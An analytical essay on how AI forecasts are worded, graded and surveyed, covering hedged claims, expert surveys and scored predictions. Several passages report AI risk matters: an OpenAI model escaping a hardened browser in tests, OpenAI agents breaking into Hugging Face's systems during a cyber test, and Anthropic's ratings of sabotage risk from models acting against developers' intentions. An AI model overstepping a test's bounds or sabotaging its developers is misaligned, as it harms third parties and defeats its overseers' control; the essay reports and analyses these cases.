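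## How are forecasts about AI worded, and what do they commit their authors to?

Forecasts about AI seldom include a numerical probability. Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, collects predictions about AI every year and grades the older ones. In *2025 in AI predictions* she graded 11 forecasts about 2025, and only one gave a numerical probability. She used statements she happened to find and preferred specific claims about the near future because she could grade them sooner, so most forecasts about AI are probably vaguer than the ones she collected.

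A simple way to see what a forecast commits its author to is to ask which outcome would count against it. These examples all come from Taylor's collection:

| Form of wording | Example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation: by 2028 "we could reach" AI with beyond-human reasoning | Nothing, because "could" allows for failure |
| Conditional trend | METR, which measures AI capabilities: if a six-year trend continues to the end of the decade, AI will carry out month-long projects | Almost nothing, because the trend is itself a measure of project length |
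| Verbal probability of a vague event | Elon Musk, in 2024: AI will "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | A clear shortfall, but AI is so uneven across tasks that Taylor found this hard to judge |
| Range of dates with no probability | Ilya Sutskever: five to twenty years until AI can learn as well as a human | An arrival outside the range, but we can't tell how strongly |
| Exact event with no probability | The account @chatgpt21: a score of 75% on the test Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025 | A lower best score (it was 37.2%) |
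| Numerical probability of an exact event | Aidan McLau: a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models solves a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025 | No solution in 2025, which gave McLau a squared error of 0.36 |

Readers can also infer something about a forecaster's probability from the odds of a bet. Tamay Besiroglu bet, at 3:1 odds in his favour, that within five years AI will be able to write number theory papers good enough for a top journal, at a cost of at most $100,000 each. He would break even at those odds if the chance were 25%, so the bet shows that he thinks the chance is above 25%, but not how far above.

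### "Cannot rule out" and "could"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI made an announcement about Astra, a model it was preparing to release. Its tests had gone so well that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions for that level, and a model has to meet only one of them:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, without human intervention.
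- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed this at the launch two days later. The August statement would have been just as true if Astra had fallen short, so it should not count as a successful forecast. "Cannot rule out" describes the speaker's evidence and is compatible with both a 5% chance and a 95% chance. Only proof that OpenAI already had good grounds for ruling the level out could count against the statement.

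The statement was still useful as a reason for precautions. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and monitored every use of the model as an agent. If such measures are much less of a burden than the harm they might prevent, they make sense whether the probability is 10% or 70%. People outside the company had more use for a number, for example when deciding how much to spend on protecting their own systems.

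Astra's capability was easier to check than the August probability, but people could still disagree about it. In tests led by experts, Astra escaped from a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer behind it. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. This is strong evidence of skill, but the first condition requires success against "many" systems without giving a number. OpenAI also judged whether Astra met the condition itself. It had a reason to avoid a label that delayed its release, although the label also advertised a powerful product.

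Forecasts based on trends also often use "could". In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months. If this continued, tasks that take a skilled person days "could come into range this year", and in 2027 AI could be capable of tasks that take weeks. If AI can't do these tasks by then, Anthropic can answer that the trend did not hold, or that the paper only said "could".

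Anthropic's forecast is close to what the trend implies, but readers may also take it for an extreme scenario, because people often use "could" for the top of a range. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's starting point, managed 12-hour tasks in early 2026. If that length doubles every four months, AI reaches 40 hours, a normal working week, after about seven months and 80 hours after about eleven. Anthropic could have called this its central projection and said how likely it thought the trend was to continue.

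The researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a similarly testable forecast. Taylor quotes him as expecting the length of tasks AI can complete to double about every 170 days, on METR's tasks or similar ones, so that around the start of 2028 AI would complete two-week tasks half the time. He gave a measure, a success rate and a date, but no probability.

### Risk levels without numbers

Anthropic regularly rates the risk that its models will cause serious harm through their own actions. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of a model acting on its own, against its developers' intentions, in ways that would do much to bring about a later catastrophe. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic defined "sabotage risk" in much the same way, excluding threats in which people who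 intend harm play a central role, and rated it "very low but not negligible".

These definitions specify the outcome at risk, which many warnings about AI do not. But "very low" does not specify a probability. One reader might take it to mean 1 in 10,000 and another 1 in 50, and both could agree that the risk is not negligible.

Anthropic's later ratings kept the phrase "very low" even though the risk had risen at least once. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, quotes Anthropic's rating for that model as "very low", but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. In June 2026 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. On 24 July Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the risk from Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable generally available model, as "very low" and reported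 no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in a 186-page report on the period from February to July, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). The new label shows the direction of the change, but it would fit a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% as well as one from 1% to 5%. The size of the rise would matter to someone deciding whether to give a model access to a power grid.

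A catastrophe caused by a model would be strong evidence against a risk rating of "very low", but a year without one is only weak evidence for it. Suppose one person puts the yearly risk at 1% and another at 10%. The first expects a year without a catastrophe with 99% probability and the second with 90%, so such a year favours the lower figure by only 1.1 to 1. Ten such years would favour it by only about 2.6 to 1, and the models would have changed completely by then. Thezvi likewise warns against concluding that risk is falling because no disaster has happened yet.

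Outcomes therefore can't show in time whether these ratings are right, so readers have to rely on the evidence behind them, such as how often a model acts covertly in tests. A numerical range would let outside experts say whether they disagreed with Anthropic and by how much, though readers would still have to rely on that evidence.

### Defined words for undefined events

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, uses the Probability Yardstick, so readers can look up the probability range each of its terms stands for. It has published two assessments of how AI affects cyber attacks, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025). Three judgments in these assessments show that readers need more than a defined probability.

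In 2024 the NCSC judged that, within two years, AI would "almost certainly" make cyber attacks more numerous and more damaging. "Almost certainly" means a probability of about 95% or more, but the predicted event is much less clear. The NCSC said that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of cyber operations would show that attackers had used AI effectively. By this test, an increase caused by a war or a new criminal gang would also count in the forecast's favour. If attacks became less damaging, the NCSC could point out that it had expected AI to help defenders too.

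The judgment about how quickly attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws is easier to check. In 2025 the NCSC wrote that the time between disclosure and exploitation had "shrunk to days" and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. This time can be measured in days, but someone still has to choose which flaws to include and whether to use the average, the median or the fastest case. A few flaws exploited within an hour would barely change the median. Even a clear fall would not show that AI was responsible.

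The 2025 assessment also called the development of "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" unlikely "to 2027", meaning a chance of about 25–35%. The NCSC wrote that skilled attackers would still need to be involved. This is a bolder judgment, and later events cast doubt on it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while taking a cyber test, and in September OpenAI said Astra could find and exploit flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

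Whether the event has happened depends on what the NCSC meant. If any advanced attack by AI agents counts, the break-in is a strong candidate. If only attacks by hostile states and criminals count, it doesn't qualify, because it was a company's test that went wrong. "Advanced" is also undefined, and "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year. If we read "unlikely" as 30%, the squared error is 0.49 if the event happened and 0.09 if it did not. Reading it as 25% or 35% instead changes either figure by at most about 0.07. The unclear definition of the event therefore affects the score far more than the width of the official range for "unlikely".

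The NCSC also tends to make predictions that are unlikely to be wrong. Five of the six key judgments in the 2025 assessment contain "almost certainly". One of the five is that some systems will keep pace with AI-enabled threats while a large proportion will be more vulnerable. It is hard to imagine every organisation keeping its security equally up to date, so the judgment is probably right, but a security manager learns little from it.

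An agency can also change its official wording when it publicises its own work. The 2024 assessment stated that easier access for novice criminals would "likely contribute to the global ransomware threat". In its press release, the NCSC said that AI was "expected to increase" the threat. "Expected" is not a term on the yardstick, and "increase" is a stronger claim than "contribute", because AI could contribute to ransomware attacks in a year when their total fell.

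### Ninety percent of which code?

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it.

The 90% in Amodei's forecast is a share of code, not a probability. His deadline was 10 September 2025 at the latest, but he did not say whose code he meant or how to count it. He was answering a question about jobs, and he added that programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure.

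Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the forecast a little over seven months after he made it. Redwood, an AI safety research group, based its estimates on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) gives some figures for the rest of the industry, dating from about four months after the deadline. In the table, "merged" code is code that programmers have added to a shared code base.

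| Reading of "90 percent of the code" | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code across Anthropic | About 50%, by Redwood's estimate | False |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% on a minority of teams | True |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run only once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but hard to measure | Possibly true |
| Code across the whole profession | About 30% at Microsoft and 29% of Python functions from the US on the code-sharing site GitHub, as Nolan reports | False |

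The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, about the forecast. Claude graded it "F" and estimated that AI wrote only 20–25% of the code that reaches production. A chatbot's estimate is weak evidence, but like Nolan's figures, it suggests that the forecast was far off for the profession as a whole.

Redwood considers it charitable but reasonable to read the forecast as being about merged code at Anthropic. On this reading, the forecast was wrong at the deadline and too early. In October 2025 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that it wrote "most code" but declined to give a percentage (Michigan Public, 2025). Nolan's figure for the company in January 2026 was 70–90%. Anthropic later announced that Claude had written more than 80% of its merged code as of May 2026. The share could have been 90% by then, but Anthropic would probably have said so,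 and the deadline had passed eight months earlier.

Amodei nevertheless said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it works with, in an interview that Redwood quotes. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all code at Anthropic, he said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had written 90% of the lines of code "at least at some places". The original forecast was loose enough that he could choose a reading that came true.

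He also had a fair complaint, which was that people had taken him to predict that companies would no longer need 90% of their programmers. In the interview, published by Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he distinguished several milestones:

1. AI writes 90% of the code.
2. AI writes all of the code.
3. AI does 90% of programmers' tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing memos.
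4. AI does all of today's programming tasks.
5. Demand for programmers falls by 90%.

He called the first "a very weak criterion". Patel's comparison with compilers shows why. These programs, which translate a programmer's instructions into a form a computer can run, already write all the lines of software in a sense. Redwood guesses that even when AI writes 90% of the code, programmers are less than twice as productive, partly because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Similarly, Taylor graded the forecast "false in the relevant sense" because she does not think the number of lines is a relevant measure. One commenter replied that lines are a natural way to measure an amount of code. Both have a point, and Amodei could have prevented the dispute by adding one sentence to his forecast in March 2025.

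He didn't give a probability either, so Redwood estimated one. It took "three to six months" to mean that he thought the 90% mark was as likely to be reached before 4.5 months as after, which suggests about a 65% chance within six months. The squared error of that forecast is 0.42 if the 90% has to hold for merged code across Anthropic, and 0.12 if a few teams are enough.

Earlier in the same conversation, Amodei did give a probability, saying he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields would arrive within two to four years. The probability is fairly clear, but it is unclear what would count as such a model. A commenter on Taylor's post thought Anthropic's own version of this forecast sounded like a promise of Nobel-level discoveries, but took it to cover only tasks that a laureate could finish in hours, days or perhaps weeks.

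### Sceptics' forecasts

People who expect less from AI word their forecasts in the same variety of ways. In the most exact sceptical forecast that Taylor graded, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the tasks on a list he had drawn up for a bet with the researcher Miles Brundage. Taylor judged that AI could perhaps do one, a test of reading comprehension, and marked him correct. A commenter thought that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably also do another of the tasks, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, but two would still be within Marcus's limit of four. Marcus also said he "wouldn't be shocked" if AI reliably solved none of the tasks, which commits him to nothing.

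Other sceptical statements are much harder to test. The writer Daniel Jeffries predicted that AI "will not be doing any job a human can do" within the next year or two. This could mean that AI will not be able to do *every* human job, which almost nobody would dispute, or that it will not do even one, which a single automated call centre post might disprove. Asked when the AI bubble would burst, the AI researcher François Chollet answered "2026?" and remarked that what cannot go on forever eventually stops. Because of the question mark, he is not committed to the date, and his remark is true whatever happens.

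Andrew Ng, another researcher, thinks that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can do is "still decades away or longer". If such AI appeared in 2030, it would count against his forecast, though people would argue about whether it could really do every task. His forecast can't be confirmed until the 2040s. Lunt, whose criticism of *AI 2027* came up earlier, chose a nearer date and predicted that AI will not "substantially speed up" software projects by the end of 2027. Staff in Anthropic's research teams already estimate that AI multiplies their output by about four, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. Lunt could reply that output is not the same as finished projects, and the word "substantially" gives him room to do so. His example, that nobody will make a game of 2025 quality in a single month by July 2027, is easier to check.

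A precise denial can also be too easy. Taylor's collection includes a prediction that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Denying this would have been correct but would have shown no special insight. Matthew Barnett's forecast has some of the same weakness. He doesn't expect US economic growth to exceed 15% in any year from 2025 to 2029, or the share of Americans in the labour force to fall by more than half. Both can be checked against official statistics, but the thresholds are so extreme that AI could transform the economy without reaching them. In the same statement, Barnett says he expects *AI 2027* to look roughly correct "based on vibes" until around 2029, which can't be checked against any statistic.

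## How much does the wording of a question change forecasts about AI?

Survey researchers avoid some of this vagueness by asking AI experts for numbers, but rewording the question can still move the answers by decades. Much of the evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group that since 2016 has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences.

### Every task or every occupation

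AI Impacts asks in two ways when machines will be able to replace human workers. One question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is about "full automation of labor", when machines could take over every occupation.

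Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. In every survey, respondents have put it decades later. These are the years in which their average probability reaches 50%:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
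| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first row comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gives the occupation date as 122 years away. The last row comes from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu that reports on the fourth survey. AI Impacts ran that survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The analysis included 1,580 respondents.

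The organisers put the two questions to different people, chosen at random, so nobody had to contradict themselves. Differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain such a large gap. In the report on the 2023 survey, the organisers wrote that they did not know what caused the gap, but that it would seem to be a framing effect if both questions refer to the same event. thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds the combination of forecasts hard to believe, because it implies that AI could do AI research better than people for two generations before every job became automatable.

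The order of the questions may be part of the explanation. Before answering the occupation version, people gave dates for particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and for a job they expected to be among the last to go. This probably made them think about the hardest cases, whereas people can answer a question about "every task" without picturing any particular one. The effect is like unpacking, except that every item on this list has to come true, so a longer list makes the outcome seem further off. Some people may also have thought about customers and regulators when they read "occupation", although the organisers ask about what is feasible, not what employers will adopt.

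The gap is much smaller for early dates. In the 2023 survey, the average probability reached 10% in 2027 when the question was about tasks and in 2037 when it was about occupations. So the wording had less effect on whether respondents thought extreme automation could come soon than on when they thought it would become more likely than not.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* presents evidence that journalists have reported the earlier date, for tasks, far more widely than the later one. It combines the answers to both questions into a single estimate, which avoids choosing whichever date suits an argument. However, if the two groups were imagining different events, the combined date is not a forecast of either event.

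Changes over time are somewhat safer to interpret than the dates themselves. Between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, the task date moved 18 years earlier and the occupation date 66 years earlier, so researchers almost certainly came to expect these milestones sooner. But AI Impacts also invited people from more conferences and journals than before, which may account for part of the change.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

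The surveys also vary the form of the answer. Some respondents name the year by which they expect a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Others give the chance that it will exist within a set number of years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls these the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings.

The two forms should give matching answers. People who think there is a 50% chance within 40 years should say "40 years" when asked how long it will take for the chance to reach 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 40 years. In the 2016 survey, the median answer to the first question was 40 years, but the median answer to the second, which was put to different respondents, was 30%.

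One possible reason is that asking for the year of a 50% chance assumes that the chance will reach 50% at some point. Someone who doubts this has to write down an absurdly distant year, but can easily give a low percentage when the question specifies the years. The years in that question may also act as a hint. A respondent who sees "10 years" and "20 years" may assume that the organisers consider these dates reasonable, and so give each a higher probability than she otherwise would. This second effect would make the forecasts earlier, so it can't explain the 2016 result, but it may have made the difference smaller.

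*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) points out that it was unclear which framing was more accurate, and criticises the lack of a statistical analysis. The organisers therefore combine both framings when they calculate the published date. The gap between tasks and occupations has clearly persisted, but Portfolio.hu describes the 2024 question only as a request for a year, so its account doesn't show whether the gap between the framings has also persisted.

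### Which general AI?

Forecasts of "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, vary even more in what they refer to. Metaculus has two long-running questions about it, and neither requires the AI to be able to do a job. The question about "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation. The system must also solve common-sense language puzzles, do well on the mathematics part of a US college entrance exam, and learn an old Atari game. The question about the "first general AI system" has a longer and harder Turing test, and also requires the system to answer expert exam questions, write programs, and use a robot to assemble a model car.

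Metaculus forecasters have put the date for the second question several years after the date for the first. This gap is reasonable, since an AI could do most office work and still fail the second question's test because nobody had connected it to a good enough robot. A reader who sees only "Metaculus's AGI date" can't tell whether it comes from the question that includes an Atari game or the one that includes a model car.

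The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make and use forecasts, uses a definition based on jobs. It runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a series of monthly surveys of experts, including computer scientists and economists, and of the general public. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the arrival of a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

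- It can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as equivalent human labour.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects AGI in 2050. But this date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gives only an 80% chance. Multiplying the two gives a rough overall probability:

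| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057 or 2058, not 2050. The calculation is rough because it combines the median answers to separate questions, which may not match any single expert's views. Still, the panel's 2050 date is conditional on success, so it isn't directly comparable with AI Impacts' 2042 date, which has no such condition.

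Strictly, the panel forecast when most panellists would *agree* that AGI exists, not when AGI would arrive. Panel agreement gives the question a definite answer, but people may take years to recognise AGI, or may change their standards as AI improves. The institute has previously had to correct a report that missed this distinction and presented a forecast of what panellists would say as the probability of the event itself (see the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*). For example, a panellist who is sure that AI progress will be moderate can still forecast "20% rapid" because she expects a fifth of her colleagues to call it rapid.

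Even the institute's own summary defines the event inconsistently. A footnote describes it as AI outperforming "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. An AI that beats nine out of ten professionals but not the best would meet the definition above but not the one in the footnote.

### Definitions or people?

These two surveys suggest that differences in definition don't fully explain disagreements about AI. AI Impacts' event is harder to achieve in most respects. Machines must do *every* task, including physical ones, more cheaply than people. The institute leaves out physical work, allows failure on 10% of tasks and accepts a cost five times as high. If only these requirements mattered, AI Impacts' date should be later, but it is eight years earlier.

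The institute requires a commercial product and the agreement of a majority of the panel, while AI Impacts asks only what is feasible, which explains part of the difference. The rest may come from the respondents, since AI Impacts surveys people who have published technical papers and the institute's experts also include economists and policy researchers. The institute surveyed its panel about 16 months later, after AI had improved considerably, so timing alone would probably have made its date earlier. We can't tell from these figures how much of the difference each factor explains.

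People disagree widely even when they answer the same question. In the 2016 survey, Asian respondents expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years and North Americans in 74, though both groups were given the same definition. Experts can also disagree about a more precisely defined event. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or higher, and another quarter at around 30% or lower.

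The effect of changing the event is easier to see within one panel. In the 2026 survey, the institute also asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert's date was 2030, twenty years before the same group's date for AGI. Superforecasters said 2028 for the software tasks and 2047 for AGI. The headlines "Experts expect AI to do a day's work by 2030" and "Experts expect AI to match professionals by 2050" could therefore describe the same people's views. The answers also depended on who was asked. The public's median for the eight-hour tasks was 2037, seven years later than the experts' date and nine years later than the superforecasters'.

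### A percentage or "1 in X"

The largest effect of wording comes from a survey about human extinction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of various catastrophes. It also surveyed the public. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the institute asked for a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when it showed examples of rare events and asked for odds in the form "1 in X".

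The first answer is 750,000 times as high as the second. No plausible difference in what people know about the risk could account for that. Most likely, many people wanted to say "possible, but very unlikely" and looked for a number that sounded right. On a percentage scale, 1% or 5% sounds small, and few people would think of writing 0.0000067% (1 in 15 million). But people who have just read about risks of one in a million may choose a number in the millions without thinking much about which one.

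The experiment doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth, or even to what people believed beforehand. It also changed the format and the examples at the same time. If the examples caused most of the drop, switching from percentages to odds alone might make little difference.

A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* asked whether experts' high estimates of extinction from AI might also be a product of the percentage format. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised everyone, but that it had probably affected tournament participants less because most of the experts already had considered views. This is an educated guess, but a plausible one, since someone who has argued for years that the risk is about 10% is unlikely to switch to one in a million because the answer format changed. The format also can't explain why participants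 disagreed with one another, since they all faced the same question. The median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

### Which catastrophe, and who answered

AI Impacts asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which includes futures in which people survive but lose control for good. In 2023 it used three versions of the question:

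| What causes the outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause the catastrophe, so the last probability can't be higher than the first. But the median answer for the last was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and the means are closer together than the medians, so chance may have played a part. Still, Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern when they added a Soviet invasion to a forecast of a diplomatic rupture.

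Respondents to an older question, reproduced in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". Human extinction is only an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. Giving that outcome 5% therefore doesn't mean a 5% chance of extinction, because the figure includes other terrible outcomes and doesn't account for the chance that such AI never arrives.

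Borrowing a question from another survey doesn't make the answers comparable. The organisers of a public event at Harvard University adapted AI Impacts' general question for their audience, adding a remark about AI development being "unimpeded" and replacing free answers with bands. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the researchers in 2023. The wording may have contributed to this difference, but it can't be assumed to explain all of it, because people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are likely to be more worried than most, and more than two years had passed.

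Asking about a different catastrophe can even change which group looks more worried. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median forecast in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* was 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had been much less worried than experts about extinction. These were different groups at different times, but it is consistent to expect serious accidents and doubt that AI will wipe out humanity.

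### Quoting one number

In the 2024 survey, the median answer to AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The headline "Researchers' estimate of AI risk doubles" would be accurate for the median but not for the mean.

Medians can jump like this because people favour round numbers. If 51 people out of 100 say 10% and 49 say 5%, the median is 10%. If two people then switch from 10% to 5%, the median falls to 5%. Something similar may have happened in 2024. According to Portfolio.hu, 51% of respondents across all versions of the question gave at least a 10% chance, so the median only just reached 10%.

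Reporting only the median, as in "experts say 10%", also hides how much the experts disagree. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles for the 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

The dates for high-level machine intelligence are easy to misread in a different way, because they come from an average of everyone's probabilities. If half of the respondents think there is a 95% chance that such AI will exist by 2042, and the other half think there is a 5% chance, the average is 50%. The published date is then 2042, although no respondent thinks the chances are even.

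## How have forecasts about AI fared, and did their wording matter?

Most of the dates forecast in these surveys are decades away, so nobody can score those forecasts yet. But people have graded several sets of short-range AI forecasts whose dates have passed. Some forecasters gave numbers, some wrote prose, and some attached a number to a loosely described event.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

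Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress over the following year. It drew 421 respondents, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, compared their median answers with what happened:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
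| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

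Epoch AI considers the benchmark forecasts mostly good, apart from Cybench. Their errors are easier to judge when compared with those of a forecast of no improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters missed by 7 percentage points, while a forecast of no improvement would have missed by only 9. On OSWorld, they missed by 13 points, but a forecast of no improvement would have missed by 48.

They did much worse on revenue, because the companies grew faster than almost anyone expected. Some respondents may also have confused annualised revenue (the current rate of income scaled up to a year) with income over the whole of 2025. This was probably not the main reason for the error, since only two of the 33 people who explained their answers clearly made that mistake, although 22 were too vague to tell. The survey also gave an outdated starting value. The true figure at the end of 2024 was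 about $6.4 billion, and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, so a better starting value would have removed only a small part of the error.

All of these are point predictions, so they can't be tested for calibration. The spread of the 421 answers doesn't help, because it measures how much people disagreed, not how unsure each of them was.

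The same survey also asked for four probabilities. OpenAI then rated its models' risks as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, and respondents gave the chance that each rating would rise by one level:

| Area | Median probability of a rise | Did it rise? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
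| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, from medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category | Not scored |

Epoch AI judges the forecasts by which side of 50% they fell on, so it counts the first two as correct and the third as a mistake. The average squared error of the three is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three outcomes are far too few to judge calibration, especially when all three depend on the same company's models. We can conclude at most that respondents underestimated the biological and chemical risks, or at least how soon OpenAI would raise its rating. They doubted that models would give much help to people with only basic training, and Epoch AI notes that a separate study found superforecasters and biology experts making a similar mistake.

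Even questions this precise were awkward to resolve. One became unanswerable when OpenAI changed its categories. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, which doubled the forecasters' error. The RE-Bench result comes from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and a stronger model might have scored higher. OpenAI has since said that SWE-bench Verified contains flawed tests and that models saw some of the solutions in training, so the 80.9% result may not measure what the forecasters had in mind.

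Accuracy over one year is also little evidence of who is right in the long run. Half of the respondents expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. One reason is that people can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of *AI 2027* and Ege Erdil, who expects general AI to take decades. They differ mainly over how much a high score matters outside the test.

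### The 2016 survey, scored

AI Impacts' first survey of researchers, in 2016, also asked when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a hit song. Respondents estimated how many years it would be until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Some of those forecasts came due within a few years, and Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, checked the median answers six and a half years after the survey.

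The survey's definition of "feasible" made the forecasts harder for Levermore to score. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year, should it choose to, but Levermore could only see what laboratories had done and announced. He therefore allowed a year for the work and scored the forecasts as they stood after five and a half years. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, compared with about nine implied by the researchers' probabilities.

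Their Brier score was 0.19. Someone who knew in advance that 10 of the 32 tasks would be achieved, but not which, could have said 31% every time and scored 0.21. So the researchers did a little better than this, without the benefit of hindsight. Levermore also tried changing their forecasts:

| Change to the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.19 |
| Every date 20% further away | 0.25 |
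| Every date brought forward by a factor of 1.2 | 0.21 |
| Every date moved by a factor of 1.5, either way | 0.26 to 0.27 |
| Dates shuffled at random between tasks | 0.31 |

The last row suggests that the researchers had some idea which tasks would come first, though Levermore shuffled the dates only once. They were about right on the overall speed of progress, but AI improved faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics.

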